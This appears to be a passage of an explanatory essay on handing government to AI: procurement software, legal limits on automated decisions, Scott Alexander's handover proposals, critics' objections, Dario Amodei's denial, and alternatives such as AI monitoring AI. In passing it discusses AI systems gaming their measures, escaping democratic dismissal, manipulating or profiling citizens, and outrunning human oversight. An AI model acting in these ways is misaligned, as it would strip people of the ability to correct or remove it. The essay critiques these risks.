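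Rama had announced that Diella would choose who won state contracts, but in practice it helped Albanians with paperwork and addressed parliament by video as an avatar. There is no sign that it has awarded a contract, so we can't learn from Albania whether AI reduces corruption.

A simple example helps test whether the plan could have worked. Suppose a ministry wants a road and scores each bid out of 100. The cheapest bid gets full marks for price, and a bid that costs twice as much gets half marks. Inspectors rate the quality of each proposal. Firm A offers a lower price, but firm B offers better quality.

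| | Price | Quality rating | Score if price counts for 60 and quality for 40 | Score if price counts for 70 and quality for 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | €10 million | 60% | 84 | 88 |
| Firm B | €12 million | 90% | 86 | 85 |

An official who wants A to win can set the weights at 70 and 30 before anyone bids, and a machine that applies them correctly will give A the contract. The official could also write a requirement that only A can meet, or pressure the inspectors.

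Bid-rigging inflates prices before the software receives any bids. If firm A could build a road for €8 million, but its rivals have agreed to bid €12 million and €13 million, A can safely bid €10 million. The software correctly picks the lowest bid, and the public overpays by €2 million. Software that compared thousands of tenders might detect firms taking turns to win, which would be useful, but somebody would then have to investigate. In Albania, the suspects included people at the agency that built the software.

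### When officials may delegate to a machine

Several countries already limit how much an official can leave to a computer. German law has allowed fully automatic administrative decisions since 2017, but only where a legal provision authorises them and the official would have no discretion. Under this test, a computer could add up the scores for the road but could not decide whether a firm's safety plan deserves 60 or 90 per cent, which requires discretion.

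A 2018 Australian case shows what can happen when nobody has settled in advance whether a computer's output counts as an official decision. A tax office computer had produced a letter that appeared to let a man called Pintarich off some of the interest on a tax debt. The tax office later said the letter was a mistake. The majority of a federal court agreed that there was no binding decision, because no official had reached the conclusion in the letter. This rule leaves decisions to human officials, but it also meant that Pintarich could not rely on what the tax office had told him in writing.

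American courts have held since 1928 that Congress may delegate power only with an "intelligible principle" to guide whoever receives it. An instruction to award a contract to the bid with the highest score under a given formula would easily meet that standard, but an instruction to "govern well" would be much harder to defend.

For procurement, rules like these suggest that a legislature should authorise the system and publish the scoring formula, that a losing bidder should be able to get reasons and appeal, and that a named official should answer for the result. The Albanian government's position in November 2026 is compatible with all of this. But a human signature can become a formality. An official who approves 200 recommendations in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, which is rarely enough time to disagree with one.

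### Alexander's five proposals

Some people in the AI industry think governments will, or should, hand over far more than tenders to AI. In October 2026 Scott Alexander, an essayist with a large following in Silicon Valley, defended the idea in "Against Against Handover". Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains the essay's main distinction, which is between successionists and handoverists. Successionists believe AI should replace people as rulers of the Earth even at the expense of human interests. Handoverists put human interests first, but think AI systems in positions of control might serve those interests best, provided the systems are aligned, meaning that they aim for what is good for people. Alexander rejects successionism and finds handoverism plausible.

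A government does more than provide services that a machine could take over. It also decides who pays for a service and who goes without it, and it can imprison people who refuse to comply. A handover is therefore easier to defend for work such as issuing passports than for much of the rest of government. The Technocrats' comparison with a telephone company fit much of government badly for the same reason.

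Alexander has five proposals, which run from the weakest to the strongest. Most of the names come from politics and say a good deal about the kind of power involved:

- **Kemalist AI.** Kemal Atatürk founded the Turkish republic, and the Turkish army long saw itself as the guardian of his principles. On that analogy, elected politicians would govern and an AI would step in if they broke the basic rules.
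- **President Claude.** Claude is the AI model made by the company Anthropic. The name suggests an AI in charge of the executive, in a state that may otherwise look familiar.
- **Parliament of Angels.** Here power would presumably lie with a number of AI systems instead of one.
- **Night Watchman.** Political philosophers use this term for a state that protects people from violence, theft and fraud and otherwise leaves them alone. Such an AI would have few duties, but to carry them out it would need more force than anyone it might have to stop.
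- **God.** People would build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it was fully aligned, and let it decide what to do. According to Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, Alexander seems to favour this version and suggests prompting the AI with "please arrange the world as you see fit".

Teslo, a scientist and writer, complains that concrete accounts of how any of this would work are hard to find. She thinks the best attempt is *AI 2040*, a proposal by prominent members of the AI safety community.

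The usual argument for handing control to AI starts with driverless cars. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reports that supporters reason that once statistics show machines drive more safely than people, it makes sense for people to drive much less. By the same logic, they argue, once AI can cure diseases and prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to give it control is irrational and perhaps unethical.

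The driverless car analogy makes a strong case for letting AI run a disaster warning system, but it is less useful for politics. Nobody wants a crash, so the number of crashes is a reasonable measure of how well the car drives. Passengers still choose where to go, however, and politics is largely an argument about which goals to pursue, with no equivalent count that both sides would accept.

The number of people who hold this view is uncertain. Parekh relays Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside the big laboratories accepts some version of handover, and a higher share of people in core jobs inside them. Teslo based the figure on her impression from talking to people during three weeks in San Francisco. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, told Mills that it was "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles". OpenAI is Anthropic's main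 competitor, which may affect how he describes circles close to Anthropic. Not everyone who expects a handover thinks it would be good. Teslo quotes one builder of AI who called rule by a benevolent machine "not my preferred outcome" but saw everybody dying as the only alternative once superintelligence exists.

### "I do not consent"

Teslo cannot see what democracy would mean after a handover, or when most of humanity would have agreed to it. She also doubts that anyone could establish that an AI was benevolent. She objects even if the AI turns out to be kind and competent, because people would then be "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation whose direction they could no longer choose.

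Despain Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, goes further and writes "I do not consent". He argues that perfect alignment is impossible because every person and every group is a coalition of competing wants, which leaves nothing consistent to align with. No settlement can satisfy all of those wants, so "a permanent peace means permanent losers", and he argues that the losers are right to resist.

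This is a stronger version of a problem from the road with one ambulance. The ten people who live far from help lose the vote this year, but they can campaign, make a deal with some of the ninety, or wait for a council that thinks differently. Under a permanent optimizer they would lose every year. A defender of handover could answer that a clever ruler might move the ambulance back and forth or pay for a second one. Such compromises would help with ambulances, and probably with many other disputes that look like fixed contests but leave room for a bargain. They would not help where one side's aim is to stop the other from getting its way at all, as in an argument over whether to ban something.

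A referendum would answer part of the objection about consent, but voters could not consent for people born later. Despain Zhou says he entered the debate because his daughter was about to be born. Ordinary constitutions also bind later generations, but they usually include a procedure for amendment. The strongest of Alexander's proposals would leave amendment up to the AI.

### What people have told pollsters

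Survey answers about AI in government depend heavily on the question. IE University in Madrid found in 2019 that about a quarter of Europeans favoured letting an AI make important decisions about running their country. In 2021 its researchers asked about reducing the number of members of parliament and giving those seats to an AI with access to people's data. Overall, 51 per cent of Europeans were in favour. Support was 66 per cent in Spain, while 69 per cent of British respondents were against.

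The higher figure may reflect a wish for fewer politicians more than enthusiasm for machines, because the second question also offered people fewer politicians. That idea is popular by itself. In 2020, about 70 per cent of Italian voters backed cutting their parliament from 945 members to 600. Both surveys also came before most people had talked to a capable chatbot, so opinions may have changed in either direction.

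Recent American polls on AI mostly cover issues other than handing it government. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, cites a 2026 Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57 per cent of Americans opposed a data centre in their community and 77 per cent worried that data centres would raise electricity costs. People's views on local data centres may differ from their views on letting an AI award contracts. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, calls handover extremely unpopular with the general public. That is probably true of the strongest versions, since few people would choose to be ruled permanently by anything. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate, evidently expects voters to oppose handover too. He said in November 2026 that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity,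 "not to robots, not to agents".

Even if these polls had found high support, they would not justify handing government to AI, because people who tell a pollster they like an idea have not agreed to be governed that way.

### Amodei's denial

On 25 November 2026, Mills reported that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity should, in many cases, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills linked this view to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and mentioned an old company slide describing a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

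Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to Castro, he wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. He compared such a handover to autocracy, which people have also defended because it gets things done. He also said the report had confused an AI that governs society with one that does a particular job from start to finish, such as designing a cancer drug.

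This is close to the weak claim of technocracy, that people choose the ends and machines find the means. Rival executives also oppose a gradual handover. Sam Altman of OpenAI called it a "terrible idea", and Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that people "should not be okay" with it. Amodei accused unnamed competitors of "vibes-based" positioning, because they talk about human control while building much the same products as everyone else.

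Critics doubted him because of his earlier remarks, several of which Mills lists. In February 2026 he said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay he described one possible economy in which AI systems would distribute resources according to what they thought it made sense to reward in people, with values that might derive from human ones. He had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) pointed out that his reply did not address the earlier remarks.

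Williams thinks it is reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz (2026) disagrees in *Being Against Handoverism* and considers the denial consistent with everything Amodei had said in public. He traces the slide to a 2023 presentation and doubts that it received full corporate approval.

The remark about safety is easy to reconcile with the denial, because a hospital can use an AI to set drug doses and remain under democratic control. The economy described in the 2024 essay is much harder to reconcile with it, because deciding what to reward in people means deciding who gets what, which is a large part of governing. But Amodei offered that economy as one possibility among others, and a single speculative passage is weak evidence of what he wants.

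The distinction between governing and doing jobs may also matter less as AI takes on more jobs. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose biggest fear is that within five to twenty years people will "have no idea what is happening anymore" in finance, politics and science. A parliament could hand over power to AI without a vote or a specific date. It would keep all its legal powers but be unable to use them, because its members could not tell whether an AI system's account of the budget was true.

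Amodei sees a form of this danger in his own industry, warning that AI might build its successors too quickly for people to control. He said meaningful human supervision should continue. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic said Claude was already writing more than 90 per cent of the company's code in September 2026.

### No stable alternative

Mowshowitz accepts that handover is a bad outcome that hardly anybody wants. But he complains that the people who reject it have nothing to put in its place, which he sums up as "The Plan is No Plan". He thinks every alternative he has seen, except not building superintelligent AI, either involves something worse or would soon collapse. He also thinks company leaders talk about democracy in the hope that somebody will work out the details later.

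The best alternative he discusses comes from the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wants people to stay in control by using AI to monitor AI. Well-behaved systems would have to stay ahead of badly behaved ones, so that no dangerous system became strong enough to do great harm. Barak concedes that this will fail at the present pace of development. It would require a limit on the speed of progress, and he does not know a good way to set or enforce one. Apollo Research, a research group, more modestly proposes that companies report to the government how much of their AI development they have automated. These reports would show officials how far a handover had gone, but would not stop it.

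Parekh expects billions of AI systems working for eight billion people, with no single system in charge. This would spread power out, but it leaves open who would settle disputes between the systems or stop some of them from combining.

Competition is the main reason to think these arrangements are unstable. Suppose two companies each have a committee that takes a week to review what its AI proposes. If one abolishes its committee, it can act every day while the other acts once a week. The second company then has to follow or fall behind, even if both would rather have kept their committees. The same pressure applies to armies, and perhaps to governments. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee who says that organisations tend to end up "giving more of oneself" to AI, whatever they intended.

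Governments can regulate competition, however. Airlines would save money by skipping inspections, but they mostly don't, because governments ground the ones that do. A similar rule for AI would need to cover every country able to build a powerful system. Mowshowitz's preferred option, an agreement not to build superintelligence, would need the same coverage, so it is exposed to some of the instability he finds in the other options. He may still be right that it is the least bad choice. His argument is a good reason to worry about gradually losing control, but not a reason to speed up that loss by deliberately handing over power.

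### A guardian and a god

The weakest and strongest of Alexander's proposals do very differently on the questions of knowledge, objectives and legitimacy.

A Kemalist AI would only need to notice breaches such as a president cancelling an election or ignoring a court, which newspapers usually report. It would not need an objective to maximise, because a constitution works more like a list of constraints. It would therefore optimise any proxy much less strongly than a planner does. The difficult cases are those where people disagree about what the rules mean, such as whether a government that postpones an election during a war is protecting the constitution or destroying it.

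Turkey's experience raises doubts about the legitimacy of an unelected guardian. The army forced out elected governments in 1960, 1971 and 1980, and the military regime that took power in 1960 hanged the prime minister it had overthrown. The generals decided for themselves when the republic was in danger. An AI guardian might be more consistent than generals and would have no officers to promote, but it would still need someone with authority over it. If each intervention lapsed after 90 days unless voters confirmed it, people could correct a mistake. Without such a rule, the weakest proposal carries much of the danger of the strongest, because a guardian that can remove any government holds the final power.

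A godlike AI might know more than any planner in history. It could also run experiments to discover what nobody yet knows, so even Hayek's best argument against central planning would lose much of its force. People would be the ones lacking knowledge, because they would have to be sure of the AI's values before giving it power. An instruction to arrange the world as it sees fit contains no objective, so the AI's existing values would become the government's objective. People would therefore have to settle the entire political question through the tests they ran beforehand. Once the AI was in charge, its legitimacy would depend on good results, but nobody would have the power to act if the results turned bad.

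### What AI might do better than earlier planners

Soviet planners learned what people wanted mostly from reports, and Stafford Beer's meters in Chile would have measured whether people approved but not why. An AI could ask people directly what they want and why. It could talk to all hundred people on the ambulance road in one evening and learn that the road floods in March and that most of the ten are over eighty. It could then explain what a second ambulance would cost and ask again. Conversations like these might bring out much of the local knowledge that earlier planners missed.

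People could lie to an AI ruler. A resident who wants an ambulance stationed nearby, for example, has good reason to claim a weak heart. Privacy is also a problem. Despain Zhou found that a current Claude model could often identify him from his unpublished essays, and even from as few as ten or twelve messages in a conversation. Secret ballots let voters oppose a government safely, but a ruler that learned people's wishes by talking to them might know exactly who wanted it removed. Those conversations could also influence what people want, and it would be hard to tell whether they already held an opinion or had got it from the AI.

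An AI needs no salary, bonus or promotion, so it would not have the Soviet manager's reasons for hiding a machine or the English hospital manager's reasons for cancelling follow-up appointments. But those reasons would still apply to every person who supplied its figures and every firm that bid for its contracts. Even without these incentives, an AI trained to score well on some measure might pursue that measure in ways that defeated what its developers intended.

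An AI might also revise policy more easily than a human government. China took 35 years to abandon its one-child limit, partly because so many officials had built careers on enforcing it, even though some leaders had doubted the limit almost from the start. An AI could revise a policy the day after the evidence changed. It could also revise its aims, but people would welcome that only if the new aims were better. Someone has to judge whether they are, and if the AI does so itself, an error in its values may lead it to approve further errors.

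Those who build the system, or control its builders, have their own interests. nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 per cent, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. The post describes this figure as largely a guess. Most of the risk involves a head of government, and only about 8 percentage points come from routes that involve a company leader alone, because a company would have to get past its own state. On this view, solving alignment would still leave the political problem of whom the AI obeys. Alexander would avoid this by having the AI obey nobody, but somebody would have to train it and declare it ready, and could do so with their own interests in mind.

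Making an AI's rule permanent also increases the expected harm from bad values. Suppose an AI has passed every test, but there is still a one in ten chance that its values are bad. If voters can dismiss it every four years, and each time have an even chance of recognising the problem, a bad AI will last eight years on average. If nobody can dismiss it, a bad AI will last the whole of the next century. Given the one in ten chance, the expected time under bad rule is about ten months if voters can dismiss the AI and ten years if nobody can.

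Elections would also carry a risk, because voters might replace a good AI with a worse politician. A supporter of permanent rule has to believe that this risk is greater than the risk of permanent rule, and so has to be very confident in the tests. Anyone that confident could also propose a four-year term and expect the AI to win again. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Such training would make a fixed term easier to enforce, but it would not apply under the fifth proposal, because no one would be left to oversee the AI.
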